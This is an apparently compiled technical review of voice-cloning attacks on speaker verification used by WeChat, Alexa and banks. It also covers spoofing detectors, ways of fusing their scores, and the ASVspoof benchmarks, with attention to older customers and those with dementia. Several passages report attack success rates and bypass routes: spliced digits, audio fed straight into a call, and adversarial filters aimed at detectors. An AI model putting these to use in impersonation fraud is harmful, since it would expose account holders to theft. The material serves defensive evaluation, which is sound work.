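Wenger and colleagues cloned voices from at most a few minutes of speech and tested the clones on products already in use. WeChat, a Chinese messaging and payment app, lets users log in by reading out the same eight-digit number each time. Fourteen volunteers played clones of their own voices to it through a loudspeaker, and nine were able to log in. All 14 also found at least two cloned commands that worked on Amazon's Alexa, and some of these commands opened private emails and calendars.

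The most realistic recent study, *From One Stolen Utterance* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, May 2025), allowed the attacker one clip of each victim, no longer than 15 seconds, and ready-made cloning software with no manual adjustment. It tested five cloning systems on eight verification systems, with speech from over 7,000 people. Attack success rates were above 96% for open-source verification systems, 81% for closed commercial ones and 93% for smart speakers. WeChat accepted clones of 80.56% of victims.

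The researchers also attacked an unnamed nationwide bank. Cloned voices of more than 69% of victims got in within three attempts. They also report a figure of 45.37%, which is probably the success rate for single attempts. The bank acknowledged the weakness and asked for a six-month delay before publication.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, used much more speech, 20 minutes from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They describe only one system, ECAPA-TDNN, trained on celebrity clips, although their abstract refers to commercial systems. They set its threshold to admit one stranger in 10,000, and it still accepted between 43% and 83% of the clones.

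| Attack | Target | Victim's speech | Attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice conversion, 2021 (Wenger and colleagues) | Microsoft Azure | 30 to 120 seconds | 7% |
| Text-to-speech, 2021 (Wenger and colleagues) | Microsoft Azure | 30 to 120 seconds | 26% |
| Text-to-speech, 2021 (Wenger and colleagues) | WeChat | 20 sentences | 22% |
| Text-to-speech, 2021 (Wenger and colleagues) | Amazon Alexa | 20 sentences | 62% |
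| Cloned voices, 2025 (Wang and colleagues) | A nationwide bank | Up to 15 seconds | 45% |
| Voice conversion, 2026 (Hong and colleagues) | ECAPA-TDNN | 20 minutes | 43% |
| Text-to-speech, 2026 (Hong and colleagues) | ECAPA-TDNN | 20 minutes | 56% and 83% |

The Azure figures are averages over two groups of native English speakers. The laboratory model Hong and colleagues attacked had no separate spoofing detector, but the University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* (2023) reports that researchers there also got past systems that had one.

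### Thresholds and channels

The figures in the table don't support ranking the bank as safer than Alexa, or 20 minutes of speech as better for cloning than 15 seconds. Wang and colleagues had more success attacking open-source systems, one of them also based on ECAPA-TDNN, with 15 seconds of speech than Hong and colleagues had with 20 minutes. Different cloning software and a stricter threshold could easily account for this.

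An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose that ten clones score 0.86, 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.71, 0.69, 0.65, 0.62, 0.57 and 0.49. A threshold of 0.60 would accept eight of them, a success rate of 80%, while a threshold of 0.73 would accept only four. With the genuine scores used earlier to explain thresholds, the stricter setting would also raise false rejections from one call in ten to three in ten. Studies therefore need to report the false-rejection rate alongside the success rate. Hong and colleagues report how often strangers were rejected but not how often genuine speakers were, so their results don't show whether customers would have tolerated that threshold.

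In one test, cloned voices had average similarity scores of 0.56 to 0.68, which overlap with the range of 0.6 to 0.8 that the study describes as usual for genuine speech.

The channel is the route the sound takes to the verification system. Kamel and colleagues complain that most attack studies feed audio files straight into the software, with no loudspeaker, microphone or room in between. Wenger and colleagues used loudspeakers with WeChat and Alexa, and the type of loudspeaker made no noticeable difference. Jin and colleagues found that a simulated telephone line made clones sound worse, but they did not measure whether a verification system would reject more of them. A narrow telephone signal could help either the attacker or the verification system, since it removes both flaws in a clone and details that distinguish real voices. Results from files, apps and smart speakers may therefore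 not apply to a bank's telephone line.

Poor recordings of the victim used to be a serious obstacle to voice cloning. In 2021, Wenger and colleagues added noise to victims' speech before cloning it, and the attacks' success rate dropped to zero even at the lowest noise level. *Continuous Autoregressive Modeling with Stochastic Monotonic Alignment for Speech Synthesis* (2025) compared several models as noise increased. The similarity of an older model's clones to the original voice fell from 0.61 to 0.51, while the strongest new model's fell only from 0.88 to 0.85. The noise was probably much fainter than in the 2021 experiment, so noisy recordings may still offer some protection.

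### What repeated attempts add

If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and one result has no effect on the next, the chance of getting in at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Azure accepted 25.5% of the text-to-speech clones. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed against 95% of victims (1 − 0.745¹⁰), but Wenger and colleagues got at least one of ten phrases accepted for only 62.5% of victims. Repeated attempts at the bank also succeeded less often than independence would imply, if 45% is indeed its rate for single attempts.

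| Target | Attempts accepted | Number of attempts | Victims breached, by the formula | Victims actually breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, 2021 | 26% | 10 | 95% | 62.5% |
| WeChat, 2021 | 22% | 6 | 78% | 64% |
| A nationwide bank, 2025 | 45% | 3 | 84% | 69% |

The formula overestimates the risk because attempts on the same person are not independent draws from the average. Some voices are much easier to clone than others. Of the 40 native English speakers in the Azure test, 15 had no clone accepted, while clones of the other 25 succeeded 49% of the time in one group and 33% in the other. In an extreme case, clones might succeed half the time for half of all customers and never for the rest. The average success rate would then be 25%, but even a thousand attempts on each customer could not breach more than half of the accounts.

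Repeated attempts with the same clip are also not independent. A verification system gives identical audio an identical score, and small changes in the room or on the line may not change the score much. The WeChat volunteers played every clone twice, and for most of those who got in, the same one or two clips kept working.

A limit on attempts therefore protects some customers far more than others. If a clone has a 5% chance each time and the attempts are independent, three attempts give a 14% chance of entry and 100 attempts give over 99%, so a limit of three greatly reduces the risk. If the clone has a 49% chance each time, three attempts give an 87% chance of entry. WeChat allowed six voice logins a day, which slows an attacker down but lets them try again the next day.

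Limits on attempts affect genuine customers too, and a bank that wrongly assumed attempts were independent would underestimate how often these customers fail every attempt. If the system wrongly rejects 10% of a customer's attempts at random, all three will fail only once in 1,000 calls. But if it rejects her because dementia has changed her voice since enrolment, the second and third attempts will probably fail for the same reason.

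### Are older or impaired voices easier to clone?

Nobody appears to have tested whether cloned voices of people with dementia get past speaker verification. Wang and colleagues found that a victim's age made little difference to the success of attacks, and that attacks on women succeeded only 3.2% more often than attacks on men. On Azure in 2021, the success rates for one group of speakers were much further apart, at 47% for women and 8% for men. Newer cloning software may work well on a wider range of people, but a result for the general public is weak evidence about voices altered by illness.

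Jin and colleagues also compared age groups and found nearly the same similarity scores for the clones in each. For the model with the highest scores, they were 0.60 for speakers under 20, 0.62 for those in their twenties and 0.61 for those 30 and over. The last group is too broad to show how similar clones of 80-year-old speakers would be.

*Cross-Linguistic Persona-Driven Data Synthesis for Robust Multimodal Cognitive Decline Detection* (2026) describes cloning older people's voices from recordings in clinical and public collections. The clones were made to train software that detects cognitive decline, so they didn't need to pass as particular people.

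Experiments with other unusual voices suggest that they may be harder to copy. In *Finding My Voice* (2025), a study of children with disordered speech, ordinary cloning from one sample reached a similarity of only 0.52, below the 0.6 that the paper cites as acceptable for verification. The software had not been trained on children's voices and often gave them the pitch of an adult woman. A method designed for these children reached 0.62, so the protection may last only until somebody trains a model on similar voices. *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026) calls it an open question whether cloning from a short sample preserves what identifies a speaker with dysarthria.

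Dementia might also make spoofing easier, however. Winterlight's recordings of people with more severe Alzheimer's disease were more alike than those of people with milder disease, so a rough clone of such a voice might be close enough. Old recordings could also help an attacker. Suppose a man enrolled with a bank at 70, developed dementia, and sounds different at 78. A clone made from a family video filmed when he was 70 might match his voiceprint better than he does. If the bank then lowered the threshold to stop rejecting him, the clone would be even more likely to pass.

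Researchers could settle much of this without attacking a bank's system. With consent, they could clone the voices of people with dementia and of a similar group without it, using samples of equal length, and compare how often one verification system, at one threshold, accepts the clones and the real speakers. Repeating the test a year later with the original voiceprints would show whether the clones had begun to score higher than the real speakers.

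## How spoofing detectors work and how they are joined to speaker verification

A bank can add a spoofing detector to stop such attacks. The detector estimates whether the sound came live from a person, whoever that person is. It can't replace speaker verification, since a thief speaking live in their own voice should pass even a perfect detector. The bank therefore needs both, and a rule for combining their results.

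### Traces of a loudspeaker or a second room

When a customer talks into a phone, the sound travels a few centimetres in one room. A replayed recording has also passed through the attacker's microphone, a loudspeaker and usually a second room. *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection* (2025) simulates each stage separately because each one changes the sound and detectors rely on those changes.

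Loudspeakers reproduce some frequencies more strongly than others. An attacker can compensate by boosting the weak frequencies before playback, and *When the Differences in Frequency Domain are Compensated* (2020) reports that this got past existing detectors. But any replay leaves either uneven frequencies or a faint ringing in the sound wave. A detector that checked for both caught about 98% of the replays with boosted frequencies and over 90% of ordinary ones. These attacks targeted systems that obey spoken commands rather than bank telephone lines.

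A mouth and a loudspeaker also send sound out in different directions. *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps* (2026) uses several microphones to map where the sound comes from, then classifies the map with a very small neural network of about 6,000 adjustable numbers. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) uses a smart speaker's microphones for a similar check. The user doesn't have to do anything extra. But an ordinary telephone call reaches the bank as a single channel of sound, so these methods suit smart speakers better than telephone banking.

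A criminal can also feed audio into a call directly from a computer. This leaves far fewer traces for a replay detector to find, because the audio doesn't pass through a loudspeaker or a second room.

### Traces of synthesis

Much voice-cloning software uses a vocoder, a component that converts a pattern of sound into the final audio. The pattern leaves out fine detail, which the vocoder has to fill in. Detectors can use small errors in that detail to identify a fake, even when listeners notice nothing. Older detectors measured features that engineers chose by hand, while newer ones learn from examples which details matter.

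Detectors learn from examples, so they are best at catching fakes similar to those in their training data. Rohdin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge*, trained a detector on eight synthesis methods and tested it on eight others. The detector clearly separated three of the new methods from genuine speech, probably because they shared components with methods in the training set. It struggled with a system that joined snippets of real recordings. Such a fake is mostly genuine human speech, so its only flaws may be at the joins.

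### From a four-second clip to a score

*Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0* (Tak, Todisco and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that researchers still use widely. The system first trims or repeats the recording to make a clip of 64,600 samples, which lasts about four seconds at 16,000 samples a second. Wav2vec 2.0, a self-supervised speech model, then turns the clip into 201 lists of 1,024 numbers, one list for every 20 milliseconds. The model had already been trained on 436,000 hours of unlabelled speech in 128 languages, none of it fake.

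Another layer shortens each list to 128 numbers, which go to a classifier called AASIST. AASIST summarises the clip as two networks, one whose points are moments in time and one whose points are bands of features. It compares the points and gives more weight to the most informative connections. It then merges the two networks so that it can detect a flaw that affects one band at one moment. The last layer reduces the resulting 160 numbers to two outputs, one for genuine speech and one for fake.

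The score is the difference between these outputs. For example, outputs of 2 and −1 give a score of 3. If the outputs are well calibrated and there are equal numbers of genuine and fake clips, that score means the odds are about 20 to 1 (e³) that the speech is genuine.

Tak and colleagues trained the speech model and classifier together on labelled recordings of genuine speech and six kinds of synthetic speech. They trained each version of the detector three times and tested the detector on speech that had been transmitted and compressed in various ways. A detector's EER is its error rate when it is set so that the share of genuine speech it flags as fake equals the share of fakes it misses.

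| Version | EER, best run | EER, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST with learned sound filters | 11.47% | 11.95% |
| wav2vec 2.0 instead of the filters | 6.15% | 6.46% |
| Attention added before the classifier | 4.48% | 6.15% |
| Augmented training recordings as well | 0.82% | 1.00% |

The averages are a better guide than the best runs. On average, the speech model and augmentation made a large difference, and the extra attention layer made little. The classifier matters less than its complexity suggests, since a much simpler one still had an EER of 1.19%.

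### What augmentation and training data add

Augmentation means distorting the training recordings, as engineers also do for speaker verification. The distortion has to suit the setting. On a second test set of audio compressed for storage or sharing, training with telephone-style distortions gave an EER of 6.64%, while training with a different kind of noise gave 2.85%. A bank should therefore use distortions that resemble its own telephone calls.

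Training on more varied fakes also helps. In *ASASVIcomtech* (Martín-Doñas, Roselló and colleagues, 2024), a detector trained on a 2019 collection had an EER of 11.79% on newer fakes. The EER fell to 8.75% when the training data also included genuine recordings that had been through four vocoders, an easy way to make fakes without cloning anyone's voice. Adding newer training data lowered it to 1.23%, and combining two detectors lowered it to 0.65%. But in the final test, which included unfamiliar attacks, the combined system's EER was 5.02% overall and 16.10% on speech from one text-to-speech system.

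Detectors can also learn to rely on accidental differences between genuine and fake training clips. Martín-Doñas and colleagues found that genuine training clips lasted from 10 to 20 seconds, while most fakes lasted about 11. Only the genuine clips and two kinds of fake began with silence. A detector could score well on such data by measuring length and silence, so for one of their systems they cut six-second pieces from random positions in the clips.

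Poor sound quality can mislead detectors in the same way. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) warn in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* that detectors trained on some older collections treat a poor recording as a sign of a fake. Such a detector could flag a genuine customer with a cheap phone on every call.

Müller and colleagues also played synthetic speech through loudspeakers and recorded it again, using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The best detector's EER rose from 4.7% to 18.2%. For one cloning system, the share of fakes it detected fell from 100% to 59%. Adding ordinary noise had little effect, so the loudspeakers and rooms had probably obscured the traces of synthesis. When the researchers trained the detector with the echoes of those same rooms, the EER was still 11%.

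Their test counted a replayed recording of a real person as genuine, because they were looking for synthetic speech. A detector that scored perfectly on it could still let in a thief with a recording of the customer. A bank therefore needs to ask which kinds of false speech a detector covers, and test it on cloned voices played through a loudspeaker as well as on clean audio files.

### False alarms on genuine callers

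A detector that wrongly flags a customer with dementia does the same damage as a verifier that rejects them. *Bridging the Age Gap* (2026) notes that older people's speech tends to be breathier, less steady in pitch and more irregular in timing. A detector trained mostly on younger people's speech could mistake these features for signs of synthesis.

Evidence on whether this happens is mixed. In *FairSSD*, Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues (2024) ran six detectors on about 900,000 genuine recordings from a crowdsourced collection. Most wrongly flagged teenagers and people in their sixties more often than other age groups. But for the wav2vec 2.0 detector, the effect of age depended on sex. At one threshold, it flagged men in their sixties about 7 percentage points more often than men in their thirties, but it flagged women in their sixties less often than women in any other age group. Accent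 had a larger effect, with the same detector flagging South Asian men 33 points more often than Australian men.

On average, the detectors also flagged people who stutter more often than they flagged fluent speakers. Stuttering differs from the hesitations of someone with dementia searching for a word, but both involve pauses, repetitions and fillers, so the result is a reason to test whether detectors flag people with dementia more often too.

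*Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) found no sign of bias by age, gender, ethnicity or first language in a different detector. The detector's few false alarms were on recordings of much lower quality. It also made more errors on shorter clips, which is a concern for a two-second passphrase.

In the study by Yadav and colleagues, one old-fashioned detector had an equal error rate of only 3.67% on the collection it was designed for, but it labelled every genuine crowdsourced recording as fake because its threshold did not work on that kind of recording.

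Testing for false alarms among people with dementia would be fairly easy, because it requires no fake speech. Researchers could run several detectors on existing recordings, such as those from drug trials, and count how many each detector wrongly flags as fake. For comparison, they would need similar recordings of people without dementia, made with the same equipment.

### Four ways to combine the scores

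The simplest arrangement runs the detector and the verifier one after the other, and the bank accepts only callers who pass both. With fixed thresholds, the order doesn't affect who gets in. The bank can see which check a caller failed, but a very good score on one check can't make up for narrowly failing the other.

Score fusion combines the two scores into one. Averaging them works badly because a high score on one can outweigh a low score on the other. Suppose both are log-likelihood ratios, with positive scores favouring the genuine customer, and the bank accepts any combined score above 0. A clone might score 6 for the voice match and −2 for being live, which averages 2, so it is accepted. A stranger speaking live might score −2 and 6, and would also be accepted.

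Kurnaz and colleagues use a formula from decision theory that prevents a high score from cancelling out a bad one. If v is the verifier's score, d is the detector's, and r is the expected share of fakes among all false claims:

combined score = −log[(1 − r) · exp(−v) + r · exp(−d)]

When r is 0.5, the clone and the stranger each score −1.3, and the bank rejects both. A customer who scores 3 on both checks gets a combined score of 3. In one of the team's comparisons, replacing an average with this formula cut the overall penalty for errors from 0.721 to 0.366.

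Embedding fusion combines the systems earlier, by joining the list of numbers describing the voice (the speaker embedding) to the list describing signs of spoofing and giving both to another network. This network can find patterns that are lost in two separate scores, but engineers can't easily tell which part caused an error. In *ELEAT-SAGA*, Asali, Ben-Shimol and Lapidot (2026) try a variation that uses the detector's score to adjust the speaker embedding before the final decision.

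Joint training adjusts the detector and verifier together, so that each learns to make up for the other's weaknesses. Some systems use a single network for both tasks. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one with three outputs: the right person, the wrong person, and spoofed speech. Because these outputs show why a caller was rejected, a bank could offer a new enrolment to a customer whose voice no longer matches, and a different check to one whose call sounds synthetic. It could also raise the assumed share of fakes during a wave of attacks without retraining the network. Compared with an earlier single-network system, this one almost halved the error score on one public collection, from 0.238 to 0.130, but did slightly worse on another, scoring 0.603 against 0.588.

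### What joint training gained and lost

Kurnaz and colleagues combined joint training with score fusion. They left the two large networks that produce the embeddings unchanged and trained only the smaller parts that follow. For the verifier, the system learns a weight for each number in the speaker embedding, then calculates a cosine similarity. For the detector, a small network takes the speaker embedding and one from the wav2vec 2.0 detector as input. The system calibrates both scores and combines them with the formula above.

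Training then reduces a cost that covers all three kinds of error:

cost = 0.9 × (share of customers rejected) + 0.5 × (share of strangers accepted) + 1.0 × (share of fakes accepted)

A system that rejected everybody would have a cost of 0.9. The researchers used ASVspoof 5, a large public collection of genuine and fake speech, to compare training two systems jointly with training the same two separately and combining their scores.

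| Measure | Trained separately | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the best threshold | 0.251 | 0.196 |
| Cost at a threshold set in advance | 0.251 | 0.210 |
| EER, customers against fakes | 11.9% | 7.6% |
| EER, customers against strangers | 4.2% | 8.0% |

Joint training made the system much better at rejecting fakes but much worse at telling people apart. Kurnaz and colleagues attribute this to the weights, which penalize accepting a fake twice as heavily as accepting a stranger. But the weights can't be the whole explanation, because the system's EER against strangers was still 7.9% after retraining with the weight for fakes set to zero. Another part of the training, which treats fakes as errors whatever the weights, may be responsible.

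The loss matters most for customers whose voices are changing, because their scores may already be close to the threshold. A bank whose customers are rarely impersonated with cloned voices might reasonably prefer the separately trained version.

The improvement against fakes was also uneven. Joint training lowered the EER to about 1% for some text-to-speech systems, but for the hardest one it was 24.2%, compared with 23.5% for separate training. The best entry in the ASVspoof 5 challenge reached a detection cost of 0.076 by combining 12 systems, which would be slower and more expensive to run on every call than a single system.

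Results can also be much worse on new data. Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2026) report in *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks* that one version of their system for a different competition had a cost of 0.052 on the preliminary test set and 0.216 on the final one. They did not yet know why the cost was higher on the final set.

### A worked example with two checks in a row

Suppose that a bank's verifier wrongly rejects 3% of genuine callers and accepts 80% of clones and 1% of strangers. Its detector wrongly flags 2% of live speech and misses 10% of clones. If the errors are independent, this is what happens to 1,000 callers of each type:

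| Caller | Pass the verifier | Pass both checks |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | 970 | 951 |
| A clone of the customer's voice | 800 | 80 |
| A stranger speaking live | 10 | 10 |

The detector cuts the success rate of cloning attacks from 80% to 8% but does almost nothing to stop strangers. It also increases the number of genuine callers turned away from 30 to 49 in 1,000.

The assumption that the two systems' errors are independent is doubtful, but it hardly affects the total number of customers turned away, which would be between 30 and 50 in 1,000, depending on how much the errors overlap. It matters more for clones, because the best ones probably fool both systems. If every clone that the detector misses also fools the verifier, 10% get in instead of 8%.

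Error rates can be much higher for some customers than the average. If the verifier rejects 10% of callers with dementia and the detector flags 8%, the bank turns away about 17% of them (1 − 0.90 × 0.92). Another automated check would raise that figure further.

Cloned calls are also presumably rare. If one call in 10,000 is a clone, a million calls include 100 clones. The detector stops 72 of the 80 that would otherwise get in, but it also turns away about 19,400 genuine callers, or roughly 270 for every clone it stops. A flag is therefore very weak evidence of fraud. The bank should respond with another check that the customer can manage, and staff should not treat the caller as a suspect.

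### Prompted phrases and digits

Changing the words on each call protects against old recordings, but digits are a weaker defence than whole phrases. An attacker who has recorded the customer saying all ten digits can splice them into any number.

Neither stops cloning software that can produce any words the attacker types. Cloned voices opened emails on Amazon's Alexa using synthesised commands, which is direct evidence that a clone can deliver chosen words. A short time limit makes this harder on a live call, but with fast enough voice conversion, the attacker could say the prompt aloud.

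Time limits also penalise customers who already find it hard to remember or read a changing prompt. A bank could help by playing a short, everyday sentence and replaying it on request. That should be easier to repeat than a string of digits, although someone with dementia might answer the sentence instead of repeating it.

### Checks on the device, number or line

Most loudspeakers contain a magnet, and most smartphones have a sensor that can detect one. In an article for The Conversation, a researcher describes an app that uses this sensor while the user speaks. The user moves the phone from side to side in a half-circle in front of their face, so the app can also work out how far away the sound is and whether its source is about the size of a mouth. In the team's tests, the app always distinguished a person from a loudspeaker at a distance of 6 centimetres, but it was less reliable further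 away.

This is good evidence against replay at close range, but the method needs a smartphone, and the user has to move it while talking. That could confuse a person with dementia and be difficult for anyone with a tremor. It also can't protect a call from a landline, or an app that an attacker has altered to accept audio without using the microphone.

Checking the number or line requires much less of the customer. Santander, for example, pairs its voice check with Phone ID, which checks the phone. An attacker with a perfect clone of the customer's voice would then also need the customer's phone or a way to imitate it. Caller ID alone is weak protection because criminals can fake the number it displays. Phone checks also fail when a customer rings from a care home or a new phone, and they don't stop a dishonest relative from using the customer's handset.

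People with mild dementia found the PRIDE app's login easy, which is evidence that they can manage this kind of check. A bank that checks the line in the background could even leave out the code that the app's users had to copy.

### Watermarks in generated speech

Companies that make cloning software can give its output a watermark, a pattern that listeners can't hear but a suitable detector can find. *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025) calls this approach proactive, in contrast to passive detectors, which look for accidental flaws.

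Watermarking doesn't require customers to do anything, and it shouldn't cause false alarms just because a voice is old or hesitant. But it works only if the attacker's software adds a watermark. Criminals can choose software that doesn't, or remove the feature from a model they run on their own computer. The watermark would also have to survive telephone compression. Finding one is a good reason to reject a call, but not finding one is only weak evidence that the voice is real.

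### Calling the customer back

With call-back, the bank ends the call and rings the number it already has for the customer. A remote attacker then needs control of the customer's telephone as well as a clone of their voice. This protection comes from the telephone network, so better cloning software won't weaken it. The attacker may still be able to divert the customer's calls or persuade the bank to change the number on file.

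Call-back requires the customer to hang up, wait, answer and remember why the bank is ringing. As with the PRIDE app's automated calls, a call-blocking device may stop the bank from getting through, and many frauds begin with this kind of incoming call. A bank could use call-back only for risky requests, such as a payment to a new recipient, and skip it when a customer only wants to know whether their pension has arrived.

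## Public benchmarks for spoofing detection

To compare detectors fairly, a bank needs results on the same recordings, scored the same way. Public benchmarks provide these, and the best known is ASVspoof, a series of competitions that began in 2015. A benchmark is a research exercise and does not certify a product under the formal standards for testing spoofing attacks. It also measures performance only on the voices and fakes its organisers chose.

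### How organisers build a benchmark

The organisers collect genuine speech, make or commission fake speech, and divide the recordings into training, development and test sets. Teams train their detectors on the first, choose settings using the second, and compete on the third. Each set needs different speakers, because otherwise a detector could do well by remembering voices. The attacks should also differ, because if the same cloning software produced the fakes for training and testing, a good score would show only that the detector had learned to recognise that software. Asali and colleagues report that the ASVspoof 2019 training set had six kinds of attack, and that 11 of the 13 kinds in the test set were new.

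Teams receive the test recordings without labels and submit a score for each. The organisers then calculate the error rates using a metric announced in advance. In the latest edition, teams could submit up to four times a day during a practice phase that used part of the test set, but only once in the final phase. With unlimited attempts, a team could have tuned its detector to the test set by trial and error.

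### From 2015 to 2021

The 2015 edition covered text-to-speech and voice conversion. According to Kamel and colleagues, its main contribution was a standard procedure. The 2017 edition covered replay, using real replayed recordings made in a variety of acoustic conditions.

The third edition, which 63 teams entered, brought these attacks together. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) describes a "logical access" task, with synthetic and converted speech, and a "physical access" task, with replayed speech. Neural networks generated some of the fakes. The replays were now simulated, which gave the organisers more control but less realism. As well as scoring each detector on its own, the organisers began to score its effect on a speaker-verification system.

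*ASVspoof 2021* (2022) points out that the recordings in these editions had little added noise and few of the traces that compression or transmission leaves in every telephone call. The 2021 edition therefore sent speech through telephone and internet connections and added a separate "deepfake" task with compressed audio of the kind people post online. It also kept a replay task.

Scores from these editions are now mostly of historical interest. A wav2vec 2.0 detector in the study by Yadav and colleagues had an equal error rate of 0.23% on the 2019 test set, leaving almost no room for improvement. The genuine speech in the earlier editions came from about 100 people recorded in studio conditions, and newer cloning software works differently from that of 2019.

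### What ASVspoof 5 contains

For the fifth edition of ASVspoof, in 2024, the organisers replaced the studio recordings with audiobook readings by nearly 2,000 volunteers, who used their own equipment in their own surroundings (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024, *ASVspoof 5*). The test set for detectors has 138,688 genuine clips and 542,086 spoofed ones from 737 speakers.

The organisers also made the attacks harder to defend against. One group of contributors built text-to-speech systems, and the organisers used the resulting fakes to train practice detectors. A second group then cloned other voices, checked how well the clones fooled the practice detectors and a verification system, and adjusted its software accordingly. The second group made the fakes for the test set only after these adjustments. A criminal with access to a detector might work in a similar way.

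The training and development sets have eight attacks each, and the test set has 16 others.

| Kind of attack | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech | 6 | YourTTS and XTTS, which clone a voice from a short sample; MaryTTS, an older system that joins snippets of recorded speech |
| Voice conversion | 3 | One that adds the background noise of the genuine recording to the fake |
| Adversarial | 7 | Fakes altered with a filter called Malafide, one called Malacopula, or both |

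An adversarial attack adds small distortions designed to mislead a particular kind of system. Earlier editions did not include Malafide, which targets spoofing detectors, or Malacopula, which targets speaker verification.

Some clips are uncompressed, and the others have been through one of 11 kinds of compression or transmission. These include MP3, internet-call codecs, four conditions limited to ordinary telephone-line frequencies, and Encodec, a codec that uses a neural network. One condition simulates a mobile phone call over the public telephone network. The organisers also trimmed the silence from the start and end of each test clip, which removed one of the accidental clues that detectors had learned to use.

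The competition has two tracks. Track 1 tests only whether a system can tell genuine clips from fake ones. Track 2 is closer to the problem a bank faces. The system receives an enrolment recording and a new clip, and must accept the right person while rejecting both strangers and fakes. Track 2 excludes codecs that telephone systems do not use. Each track has a "closed" condition that restricts teams to specified training data and an "open" condition that lets them start from large speech models such as wav2vec 2.0.

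ASVspoof 5 does not include replay attacks. Its telephone track assumes that the attacker feeds fake speech straight into the line "without any acoustic propagation", so it never passes through a loudspeaker and a room. A good result is therefore no evidence that a system would catch a carer playing a recording of the customer into a handset, and little evidence that it would catch a clone played through a speaker, which Müller and colleagues found much harder to detect.

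### Putting a price on each kind of error

Until 2024, ASVspoof ranked stand-alone detectors by equal error rate (EER). The organisers dropped it as the main measure because it relies on a threshold chosen after the results are known and treats accepting spoofed speech and rejecting genuine speech as equally important errors. Both objections also apply when a bank uses EER to judge a detector.

A detection cost function gives each error a weight instead. NIST has used such functions to judge speaker recognition since 1996, as *t-DCF* (2018) recounts. For a detector on its own, ASVspoof 5 uses:

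cost = β × (share of genuine speech rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

β = (cost of rejecting genuine speech / cost of accepting a fake) × (share of genuine speech / share of fakes)

The organisers assume that accepting a fake does ten times as much harm as rejecting a genuine speaker, and that 5% of speech is fake. That gives β = (1/10) × (0.95/0.05) = 1.9. A detector that accepted everything would have a cost of 1, so a detector with a cost close to 1 is useless.

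Entries can rank differently by EER than by cost, which reflects the balance of errors the organisers cared about. In the closed condition of Track 1, one entry had an EER of 20.5% and a cost of 0.478, while another had a better EER (19.1%) but a worse cost (0.534).

Track 2 has to count a third error, accepting a stranger who speaks in their own voice. The 2018 paper proposed the tandem detection cost function, or t-DCF, which ASVspoof adopted in 2019. It requires separate scores from a verifier and a detector, so it doesn't suit a single network that does both jobs. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, removed this restriction with an "architecture-agnostic" version, which needs only the final score. *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification* (2024) sets out the basic form, in which each term multiplies the harm an error does by how common that type of caller is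 and how often the error happens. ASVspoof 5 then rescales the total:

a-DCF = α × (share of customers rejected) + (1 − γ) × (share of strangers accepted) + γ × (share of fakes accepted)

The organisers assume that 94.05% of callers are the customer, 0.95% are strangers and 5% are fakes. Accepting a stranger or a fake is counted as ten times as harmful as rejecting a customer. The harm from accepting every stranger and fake would be 10 × 0.0095 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.595. This makes α 0.9405 / 0.595, or 1.58, and γ 0.5 / 0.595, or 0.84.

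The earlier example of a bank with two checks in a row shows how this works. The verifier alone rejected 3% of customers and accepted 1% of strangers and 80% of clones:

1.58 × 0.03 + 0.16 × 0.01 + 0.84 × 0.80 = 0.72

With the detector added, the system rejected 4.9% of customers and accepted 1% of strangers and 8% of clones:

1.58 × 0.049 + 0.16 × 0.01 + 0.84 × 0.08 = 0.15

The detector does very well by this measure, but 5% is a very high rate of fakes for a telephone line, so a bank should use its own figures. At one clone in 10,000 calls, the detector in that example turns away about 270 genuine callers for every clone it stops. It is worth having only if letting in a clone does more than about 270 times as much harm as turning away a customer. That may well be true when the alternative to the voice check is two minutes of security questions, but the detector is harder to justify for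 a customer with dementia who can't answer them. The EER doesn't account for this trade-off.

### Results, and a winner that accepted every fake

The baseline detectors in ASVspoof 5 did badly, although they had done well in earlier editions. The table gives each detection cost at the best possible threshold.

| Task | Best baseline | Best closed entry | Best open entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1, EER | 29.1% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
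| Track 1, detection cost | 0.711 | 0.244 | 0.075 |
| Track 2, a-DCF | 0.574 | 0.281 | 0.076 |

In Track 2, one baseline combined ECAPA-TDNN with the detector AASIST and had an a-DCF of 0.681, compared with 0.687 for ECAPA-TDNN alone. AASIST had once been among the best detectors, but here it added almost nothing. The open entries' lead came mostly from speech models trained on huge amounts of other audio. Nearly all the best entries also combined several detectors.

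*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) is a longer analysis of the results from 53 teams. In the closed condition, the hardest attack to detect was MaryTTS, the oldest technology in the test, and the easiest were two modern cloning systems. In the open condition, MaryTTS became one of the easiest, and the hardest was a ready-made version of YourTTS, even though the development set had included another version. The ranking of attacks by difficulty evidently depends on the detector. Tan and colleagues' single network, which does both jobs, still had trouble with MaryTTS and six of the seven adversarial attacks.

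A detector can win a benchmark and still fail at a threshold set in advance, which matters to anyone buying one. The winner of the open condition in Track 1 had a detection cost of 0.075 at the best possible threshold. For a threshold set in advance, the organisers' formula gives −log(1.9), or −0.64, provided that the scores are log-likelihood ratios. The winning system produced scores between 0 and 1, all above that threshold, so it would have accepted every fake, and its actual detection cost was 1.0. Three of the top five entries had this problem. The third-placed entry had calibrated its scores, and its detection cost rose only from 0.094 at the best threshold to 0.138 at the preset one.

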